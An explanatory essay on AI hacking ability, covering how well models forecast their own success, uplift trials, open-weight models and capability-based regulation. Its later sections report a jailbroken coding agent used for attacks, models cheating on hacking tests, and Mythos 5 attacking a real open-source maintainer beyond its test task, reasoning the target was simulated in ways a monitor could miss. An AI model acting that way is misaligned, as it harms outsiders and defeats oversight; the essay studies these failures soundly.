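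XBOW's tests also found weaknesses in the model. It was excellent at reading source code, but its results suffered more when it lost access to the running system than when it lost access to the code, even when the flaw was entirely in the code. It was less good at judging which threats mattered, and poor at deciding which commands were safe to run. XBOW described its answers about command safety as "technically right, practically wrong".

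By the autumn, newer models had overtaken Mythos Preview. It had scored 29.2% on CyScenarioBench and its successor, Mythos 5, scored 36.7%, both well below GPT-6 Astra's 59%. Graham had predicted that Mythos would look "quite dumb" beside new models within a year. FrontierCyber comes closer to answering the kind of question that Epoch AI had to leave open, because the model usually has to find the flaw itself. On a fixed set of targets, GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successful runs were substantially cheaper at equal prices per token. Greater spending on each success therefore can't explain that improvement, though it might explain some of what Glasswing's partners found.

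## Can a model say reliably what it is able to do?

Asking a chatbot whether it knows how to hack is the easiest way to find out, but its fluent answer is evidence only if a model with different abilities would have answered differently. Similarly, an employer learns little from a job applicant's claim to speak Spanish if every applicant makes the same claim.

### Where the answer comes from

A model's description of itself partly repeats its training text. That text contains a great deal about language models, but nearly all of it is about earlier ones, because nobody could test this model before it existed. A model that hacks well might therefore write that it hacks badly, because that was true of its predecessors.

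Developers also train models on how to describe themselves. If they reward the reply "I can't help with hacking", the model will tend to give that reply whether or not it can write a working exploit. The answer may also come from another model, as when Claude Opus 4.8 replies in place of Fable 5.2.

A model may also have some access to its own abilities. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments that found internal features distinguishing names a model knows from names it doesn't. Altering these features changes how often the model makes things up. However, the survey also reports that models can predict their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens, but can predict another model's just as well. This suggests that they infer it from visible behaviour, as an outsider would.

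In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models' descriptions of themselves are about themselves in particular. They measured how nine models behaved under varying conditions, such as how often a model gave up a correct answer in different academic subjects when the user objected, and asked each model to predict its own rates. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions hardly matched their behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.04 (1 would be a perfect match). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But a model's behaviour was predicted better by its answers about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28), and better still by other models' answers about themselves (0.35). Larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at predicting what was particular to them.

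Putting "you" in the question made one difference, which appeared when a high rate was harmful. Models then gave estimates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. So a chatbot's assurance that it would never help a criminal deserves some skepticism.

Blandfort and Pawar's result on ability is less damaging than it sounds. Models mostly find the same subjects hard, so there was very little to know about any one model's pattern. A model could rank the subjects using only a good general idea of what language models find difficult. It couldn't work out from that how good it is overall, which is what someone asking about hacking wants to know.

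### Two ways to be wrong about oneself

A model's forecasts of its own success can fail in two separate ways. They are badly calibrated if the stated probabilities don't match how often it succeeds, for example if it solves only 40% of the tasks it rates at 80%. They discriminate badly if it doesn't give higher probabilities to the tasks it solves than to the ones it fails.

In a made-up example, a model forecasts its success on ten hacking tasks and then solves four of them:

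| Forecast | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 |
| 70% | 5 | 1 |

The average forecast is 80% and the success rate is 40%, so the model is overconfident by 40 percentage points. To measure discrimination, researchers pair every solved task with every failed one and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the solved task has the higher forecast, counting ties as half. Here there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The solved task has the higher forecast in 12 and ties in 10, so this fraction, called the AUROC, is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

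A second model that said "40%" for all ten tasks, and also solved four, would have a perfect average and an AUROC of 0.5. It would be no help in choosing which task to attempt. The Brier score combines both qualities:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²,

where p is the forecast and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. The second model scores 0.24 and the overconfident one 0.37, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone gets by always saying 50%.

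However, overconfidence is the easier fault to correct. Someone who has seen the first model's record can read its "90%" as 60% and its "70%" as 20%. If the pattern holds on new tasks, its Brier score falls to 0.20, which is better than the second model's. The second model can't be improved this way, because it gave every task the same forecast.

### Asking before, during and after

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on programming tasks. In the first, the researchers showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python problems and asked each model, before it tried, how likely it was to solve the problem in a single attempt. They warned the models in the prompt that a later failure would be a very serious mistake. They separately asked the models to solve the problems. They switched off hidden reasoning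 so that a model could not solve a problem before giving its estimate.

Every model predicted that it would solve more problems than it did. Most were still better than chance at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable models generally did no better on either measure, except among the Claude models, which improved on both but mostly started out worse at distinguishing the problems than several of the other models.

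The second experiment added payments and a record of earlier results. A model received nine contracts in a row, each for one Python problem, and could accept or decline each one. A correct program earned a dollar and a wrong one lost a dollar. The researchers chose problems so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the text the model was reading. The researchers also told the model in its instructions that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence.

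After this experience, every model's average forecast was still above 50%, but some models behaved more sensibly. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious but no better at telling which problems it could solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and went on earning roughly nothing. All the models mostly accepted contracts when their stated confidence was above some threshold and declined them when it was below, which suggests that the stated numbers reflect whatever guides the decision. The models' poor choices came mostly from forecasts that were too high.

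The design limits what this result shows about self-knowledge. Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 problems that all the models then in the study had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A model could therefore do well by recognising problems that are hard for language models in general, without knowing anything about itself. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that models do this.

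In the third experiment, ten models repaired faults in real software, using up to 70 commands per task, and gave a new forecast after each command. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models learned more about the task. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others. None of the three experiments included hacking or had people attempt the same tasks, although another study found that models and people discriminate about equally well on trivia questions.

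### Knowing how much one knows

Predicting success at a task is different from knowing how much one knows about a topic. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, tested the latter with facts that no model could have read before. They invented between 1,000 and 64,000 diarists, each with one to eight short diary entries, and trained small models on the entries. Then they asked the models to recall all of one person's entries in order. An answer counted only if it contained all of that person's entries and no others.

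Smaller models recalled what looked like a random number of entries. With enough size and training data, models increasingly stopped at the right number, though the Flan-T5 family needed more of both. The models did no worse on people with many entries than on people with one. All of them did much better when each person's entries came in a single training document, so their difficulty was in collecting facts they had learned separately.

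Prato and colleagues take this as a sign that models can be aware of how much they know, but the evidence is narrower than that. The models had practised the same kind of question on other diarists, and they only had to stop at the right point, not state how many entries they knew. A model might stop there because its weights hold no further entries. Even if a model could list every fact it remembered about security, that would not show whether it could use those facts.

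### Newer models

Work from 2026 has not changed the answer much. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult software repairs. A fresh copy of the same model then inspected each finished repair and estimated the chance that it was correct. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed the unsuitable ones, which left 87.

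| Model | Task | Average forecast | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Software repairs | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software repairs | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software repairs | 61% | 27% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 62% | 10% |

Settling nine open conjectures is impressive, but the model's forecasts implied that it would settle about 54. Part of that gap may come from how the list was made, because a model that picks the tasks with its highest forecasts also tends to pick the ones whose difficulty it has most underestimated. The forecasts still contained useful information, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the difference between those two rates is uncertain.

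Kaddour and colleagues also asked for forecasts before the models started work. These forecasts separated successes from failures slightly better than the later inspections did for all three models, though the differences could be due to chance. One explanation is that a plausible-looking repair raises the inspecting model's estimate. Telling the inspecting copy to look for bugs brought its estimates closer to the truth, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it did so only by lowering all the estimates by about the same amount. Correcting the original forecasts using the model's record worked far better.

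*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) used the tasks closest to hacking, in which models had to type commands to configure systems and manage services. GLM-5.2, a strong open-weights model, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points on two sets of tasks, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none, so the same forecast can be nearly right for one model and far too high for another.

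Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. If hacking follows the same pattern, a model would overestimate its chances against a well-defended target and underestimate them against a poorly defended one. This is a guess, because none of these studies tested hacking or included GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2.

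### What a chatbot should say

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An August update had already added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec.

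Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec is a constitution for Claude. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI's five values often conflict. A question about hacking is a good example, because being open about an ability could help someone with bad intentions, and the Spec also tells models to minimise harm.

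Suppose a hospital's security officer and a penetration tester each ask Fable 5.2 whether it knows how to hack. "I don't know how" would be false in any sense that matters to them, because Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, which found most of the flaws in Anthropic's test. The officer might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't help an intruder, and the tester might never learn that vetted organisations can apply for a version with fewer restrictions. An equally short answer, "I can't do that in this app", would be true. "I don't know how" would be true of a small model that kept failing even with good tools and a generous budget.

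"I can but won't" is closer to the truth about Fable, and a tester who gets that answer knows to look elsewhere. But it claims too much, since even GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges, and a model is likely to be overconfident about a particular target. "Won't" is also wrong when a filter blocks the request. The answer might encourage someone to reword the request, though anyone can already read about the model's abilities in Anthropic's published reports.

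"I may be able to; tests show this much" is the best of the three answers if the system has test results. It can't rely on its own impression of its abilities, so the company would have to put the results in its instructions or let it look them up. Fable could then give its underlying model's score on Anthropic's flaw-finding test and list which kinds of security work this product blocks and allows. The officer would learn what the model can do, and the tester what this product will do. The answer has to include the conditions under which the score was measured, and someone has to update the score with each release.

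Many systems have no published hacking results, especially small models that people run on their own computers. If asked how well it can hack, such a model would probably overestimate its ability. A tester can still make its forecasts more useful by asking it to rank ten programs by how likely it is to find a flaw in each, having it try a few from the top and bottom of the list, and using those results to correct the rest of its forecasts.

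## Does it matter for risk whether a model knows how to hack?

Even with good test results, a hospital's security officer may wonder whether a model knows how to hack or only produces the right text. If someone uses the model to break into the hospital's network, the hospital loses the same records either way. This is the main argument for leaving the word "know" out of discussions of risk.

### Estimating harm without the word "know"

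An attack does harm when somebody tries it, it works, and the victim loses something. Roughly,

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

Suppose 100 criminals each attack 10 hospitals a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the hospital $500,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If a model saves each criminal enough time to attack 30 hospitals a year, the harm triples to $30 million, even if the success rate stays at 2%. If the model also doubles the success rate to 4%, the harm rises to $60 million. If the hospitals then repair known flaws faster and bring the success rate down to 1%, the harm falls to $15 million.

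These numbers depend on who can use the model, how often, and how well the victims defend themselves, not on whether the model knows anything. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that hospitals and schools may struggle to keep up because they are frequent targets with few resources. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies to write scenarios that specify the attacker, the flaws, the techniques and the stages of an attack, and to estimate the impact. A company can do all that while following Bender and Inie's proposal to describe what people use a system to do. It can likewise estimate the damage from a computer worm without deciding whether the worm knows anything.

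### What stays in the weights

The risk calculation needs a success rate, which someone has to predict if nobody has tried the attack yet. A product's past replies to customers are a poor guide. If Fable's filters failed, its replies would change at once, and nobody could have predicted the change except from a claim about the model behind the filters.

Safeguards sometimes fail. According to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, Anthropic judged in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had jailbroken Claude Code, its programming agent. IAPS describes how the group turned it into a hacking agent that needed little human direction. OpenAI has written that its models can find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards are insufficient, and that many other developers' models, including open ones, will soon be comparable.

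Publishing a model's weights permanently removes most safeguards. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't watch for misuse of their copies, close accounts, improve a filter or withdraw the model. The model may still refuse some requests, but anyone with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse. AISI didn't need to do this when it tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weights model, because the model refused tasks only occasionally and the testers could try again a few times.

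AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long open models take to catch up with the best closed ones. AISI gave two open models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also ran them on The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network. It then compared each open model's release date with that of a closed model that had done about as well.

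| Open model | Short tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI estimates that open models lag the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months using its own tasks, according to The Decoder. Lyptus also estimates that the length of task the leading models can handle doubles in the same time, so an open model can handle tasks roughly half as long as the best closed model can.

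AISI considers the results on The Last Ones weaker evidence than those on the short tasks, because a model that stalls there may lack a hacking skill or may just be bad at carrying out a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to elicit the open models' abilities, so they may be slightly better than they looked. The lag could widen again, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both large jumps in April 2026, and AISI doesn't assume that open models will match them as quickly.

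People who want to drop "know" can accept all this, since AISI estimated what models can do, without reference to knowledge. But the estimate is about what a set of weights would produce for someone who had removed the safeguards and attached a scaffold, rather than what any deployed system outputs. So when assessing risk, it is harder to drop the claim that a model can do something than the claim that it knows how.

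### What the models did for people

Even an ability that is certainly in the weights may not help the person using the model. Researchers call the difference that a model makes to people "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because it suggests an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. It also means different things to different researchers. In AI safety, it usually means that people become able to do more, especially something dangerous, while other researchers use it for any improvement in how people perform. In a trial, the calculation is simple:

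uplift = success rate of people with the model − success rate of people without it.

AISI commissioned the research institute RAND to measure this for hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half could use AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws, and they formed three complete attacks of differing difficulty. The participants included novices and people with technical experience.

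AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole attack. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. On the harder ones, nearly everyone failed with or without it. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences weren't significant either. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them some basic skills and a reason to keep going.

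The lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out an effect. With about 78 people in each group and success rates near 50%, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 16 percentage points between equally skilled groups. If half the participants were novices, chance could produce a gap of up to about 22 points among them, so a true uplift of 18 points could easily go undetected. The results on the harder attacks are even less informative about small differences, because both groups scored close to zero and so couldn't differ much.

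Safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI access had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of that half, or about one in five participants with AI access, had to ask at least three more times.

In a June 2026 RAND follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. In the earlier trial, people with chatbots had eight hours and still mostly failed the harder challenges. The researchers gave Claude Code plain instructions that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process hung.

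Several things had changed since the trial:

- The models were newer. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, models could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, as in August 2025, when the trial's most recent models were new.
- Claude Code runs commands and reads the results itself. A participant with a chatbot had to enter the commands, understand what came back and decide what to tell the model. In the Naptime experiment, tools of this kind accounted for most of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement.
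- People did much less of the work, so there were fewer chances for them to misunderstand a good suggestion or give up.
- RAND's researchers took the place of the participants. They knew that the challenges had solutions, and may have been better than a novice at noticing when the agent was stuck.

The trial compared people with and without AI, while the follow-up measured how well an AI agent did with a little supervision. No novices took part in the follow-up, so its conclusion that novices can now carry out these attacks is an inference. The inference is reasonable because the instructions were so simple, but a trial in which novices used Claude Code would test it directly. RAND also changed the models and the scaffold at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from each. The new trial could separate the two effects if some novices used the 2025 models through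 Claude Code.

The trial supports the view that risk depends on users and access as well as on the model. Several of the best models of 2025 gave people little measurable help in completing an attack, partly because people had to turn the advice into action and partly because the safeguards interrupted them. But generalizing from the trial to language models as a whole would have led to wrong conclusions within months, because the help people got from a chatbot was a poor guide to what a better model would do with better tools. Predicting that would have required knowing what models could do when connected to a computer.

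A hacking competition also provides evidence that AI helps weaker hackers more. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human teams. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate overall but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%, and the best human team beat the best AI team. But teams chose whether to use AI, so better-prepared teams may have been more likely to use it.

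Records of actual misuse support the same conclusion. Anthropic examined people who had used its models for cyber operations and rated 33% of them medium or high risk in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. It also found that attackers no longer need to be among the most sophisticated to carry out an attack from beginning to end. The figures include only the people Anthropic detected, and the share could have risen partly because Anthropic got better at detecting dangerous ones.

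Both RAND studies used targets without active defenders, which Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include. They also point out that tests of attack alone don't measure how the same models can help defenders find flaws first. They noticed one model saving time by using the progress that another had left behind on a target. A company that repairs only part of the damage after a break-in may therefore make the next attack quicker.

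### Being able to attack and tending to attack

So far, the danger has come from a person who wants to break in. A model that works alone for hours could also attack something nobody asked it to attack. How likely that is depends on both what the model can do and what it tends to do. According to AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, finding out whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance is a significantly harder scientific problem than testing what it can do.

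*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* makes the difference between capabilities and propensities precise. More of a capability never hurts, but too little or too much of a propensity can cause failure. In one example, someone must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. Someone too cautious takes the $10 and someone too reckless tries for the $500, so both miss the best option, the 50% chance of $30.

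The researchers therefore extend the hidden-ability formula from item response theory with a second S-shaped curve, so that the chance of success falls off on both sides:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)).

θ is the strength of the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, a is how sharply success drops off outside that range, and A makes the curve peak at 1. In the example, θ is aversion to risk and the range runs from −3 to 1. With a at about 1.65, someone at −1, the middle of the range, always makes the best choice. The chance of making the best choice is about 54% at 1 and about 4% at 3. If u is infinite, meaning that no amount of the propensity is too much, the formula becomes the ordinary one for a capability.

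The researchers tested six families of models on four propensities, including caution about risk and willingness to answer questions about things they don't know. They pushed the models to show more or less of each propensity and measured the change. Propensities estimated from one set of questions predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than either alone. The questions were easy so that a wrong choice would come from the model's propensity and not from a lack of ability.

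That study didn't measure hacking, but persistence might work the same way there. An agent has to keep going past the first obstacle to get the flag, but one that never gives up may start trying to get in through other people's computers. Persistent models will score higher on a test that rewards flags, but the score won't show where they would stop.

A model's ability and its tendency to misbehave seem to vary separately. When AISI measured how often models tried to cheat on its hacking tests, every model did so some of the time, but more capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less often. AISI thinks the way developers train a model strongly influences how often it cheats.

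### What Mythos 5 knew about its target

In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag task on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's hacking safeguards off. When its early attempts failed, the model attacked a real open-source project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attack didn't succeed. AISI's security monitoring alerted staff on July 28, and AISI stopped the evaluations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

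The model's ability to hack wasn't a surprise, since AISI was testing for it and had switched off the filters to see it, but where the model used it was surprising. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August, AISI's researchers admitted they were not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". Two months later, AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) announced the results of an inquiry into why the incident happened.

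*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. On a long task, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test, and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the responses so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

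With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of scope, but it attacked no less often. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues are rightly concerned that it attacked at all after such an instruction, but the instruction changed its behaviour far more than the facts did.

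Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they would call the attack harmful if asked. Only Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack, perhaps partly because it suspected it was being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time.

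Whether Mythos 5 knew that its target was real depends partly on which of its outputs counts as evidence. Its answers followed the facts, which suggests that it knew, but in its reasoning during the attack it often wrote that the maintainer was part of the exercise, which suggests that it didn't. In one case, it treated a file of instructions for AI programming assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use such assistants have the same kind of file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason for thinking the maintainer was simulated, but found no equally bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was real.

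Mythos 5 gave such reasons more often than less capable Claude models, so a simple lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model accepts the conclusion that lets it finish its task despite the evidence. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the training details to check.

There are at least two ways to describe the model's state. It may have had the fact and given it no weight. That fits the many runs in which models attacked without considering harm. Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model. Or it may have believed something false while it was working and something true when questioned. This is possible because a model's estimates depend heavily on the reasoning that came before them, as Smolin and Wilder found. Ryle's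 distinction between knowledge kept in a museum and knowledge used in a workshop covers both cases, since Mythos 5 could recite the fact but didn't use it while working.

We can't tell from the attacks alone which description is right. If a model attacks every time, its behavior doesn't show how strongly it believes that the target is real, because any degree of belief would lead to the same action. The researchers would need to test it in a situation where it sometimes held back, for example one where it gained less by continuing, and check whether its decisions followed its stated beliefs.

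The maintainer would be equally at risk under either description, but people trying to prevent the next incident might choose different remedies. If the model is misinformed, testers can correct it, though the 16 additions helped little. If it ignores what it knows or reasons its way around it, developers have to change how it is trained. People who monitor models also need to know which is the case, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may let an attack through if the reasoning describes the target as simulated. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own earlier incidents for this reason.

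Other incidents involved a simpler kind of ignorance. In four cases that Anthropic found in its own records, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the real internet. If Claude believed the targets were simulated, that belief began with what people had told it. AISI hadn't told Mythos 5 to keep off the internet, but the target AISI had defined didn't include the maintainer.

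None of this was needed to prevent the damage. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the common failure in these incidents was that nobody was monitoring the models. AISI has since tightened its controls, on the principle that a test environment should prevent harm however the model behaves. People who would leave the word "know" out of discussions of risk altogether can fairly cite this, since effective controls work whatever the model believes. But a company that puts an agent to work on the real internet can't block every way of causing harm, so it has to rely to some extent on what the model will do when it finds one that isn't blocked.

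Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges in which the assigned target was hard to reach, and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
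| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

These rates don't follow hacking ability. GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of Mythos 5 on Irregular's long simulated attacks but went after outsiders about half as often. But the two are related. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 didn't go through with an attack, the main reason they gave in their reasoning was a practical obstacle, so a more able version might have continued. GPT-5.5's 0% may partly reflect limited ability.

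The newer Claude models mostly gave the better reason, that the attack was out of scope or harmful. But they also suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it correctly wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might behave differently with real ones.

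### Capability in company policy and law

Companies and legislators have written some of these ideas into rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, defines levels of dangerous capability and what the company will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the highest level for hacking, called Critical. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them. A model also reaches it if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of complete attack on well-defended targets.

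On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on internal tests and expert judgement, it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this level. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. The company tightened access to Astra's weights, tools and networks, began monitoring the model's work for dangerous actions, and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the stricter requirements.

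"Cannot rule out" is weaker than "has", and it suits a claim about ability because failing to find an ability is weak evidence that it's missing. In later tests, Astra succeeded on AISI's Zero Energy range, which had no planted attack route. That comes close to the second way of reaching Critical, although the models started with a foothold and the network was simulated. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in some widely used software, but it solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges, which is evidence against it having reached Critical the first way. The definition also doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how good a defence has to be, so whether Astra meets it depends partly on where those thresholds are set.

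If OpenAI's rule had covered only what a product sends to its customers, nothing would have happened in August, because no customer had Astra yet. A rule based on test results, such as a working exploit for 30 of 100 chosen targets, would be clearer and easier for outsiders to check. But a company could stay below the line by using a poor scaffold or a small token budget, or by choosing targets that its model does badly on. Because OpenAI's rule uses the word "can", the company is responsible for testing its model properly.

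The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model partly by whether it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Some of these models carry "systemic risk", which the Act ties to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

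This definition is relative, so a model that was at the top in 2025 may be ordinary two years later even though its abilities have not changed. The amount of computing used in training is only a stand-in for ability. If the Act covered only outputs, legislators would have to list harmful outputs in advance or wait for them to appear. It would also be hard to say who was responsible, because hundreds of companies may build products on another company's model, each with different filters and instructions that change its outputs. Duties based on the model's capabilities apply to the company that trained it, even before anyone has built a product.

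California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to describing outputs and harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with an advanced model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model doing one of a few things. One is acting with no meaningful human oversight in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. This wording lets the law cover what a model does without deciding whether a model has intentions, which crimes like theft normally require.

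The definition also excludes harm from information that people could get in much the same form without an AI model. This is close to the idea of uplift, since only what the model adds counts under the law.

Even so, SB 53 depends on the idea of capability. It requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Its definition of that risk also covers a developer storing a model. A law about outputs alone would not cover a stored model, which produces none, but thieves who copied its weights would gain all its capabilities.

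None of these texts needs the word "know" to set out anyone's duties. But a rule based only on capability would treat Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 much the same, although one tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of the simulated challenges and the other in 0.3%. SB 53 partly covers this difference, because its list of dangerous conduct includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. OpenAI also says, in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and needs an approach that goes beyond its current Preparedness Framework.
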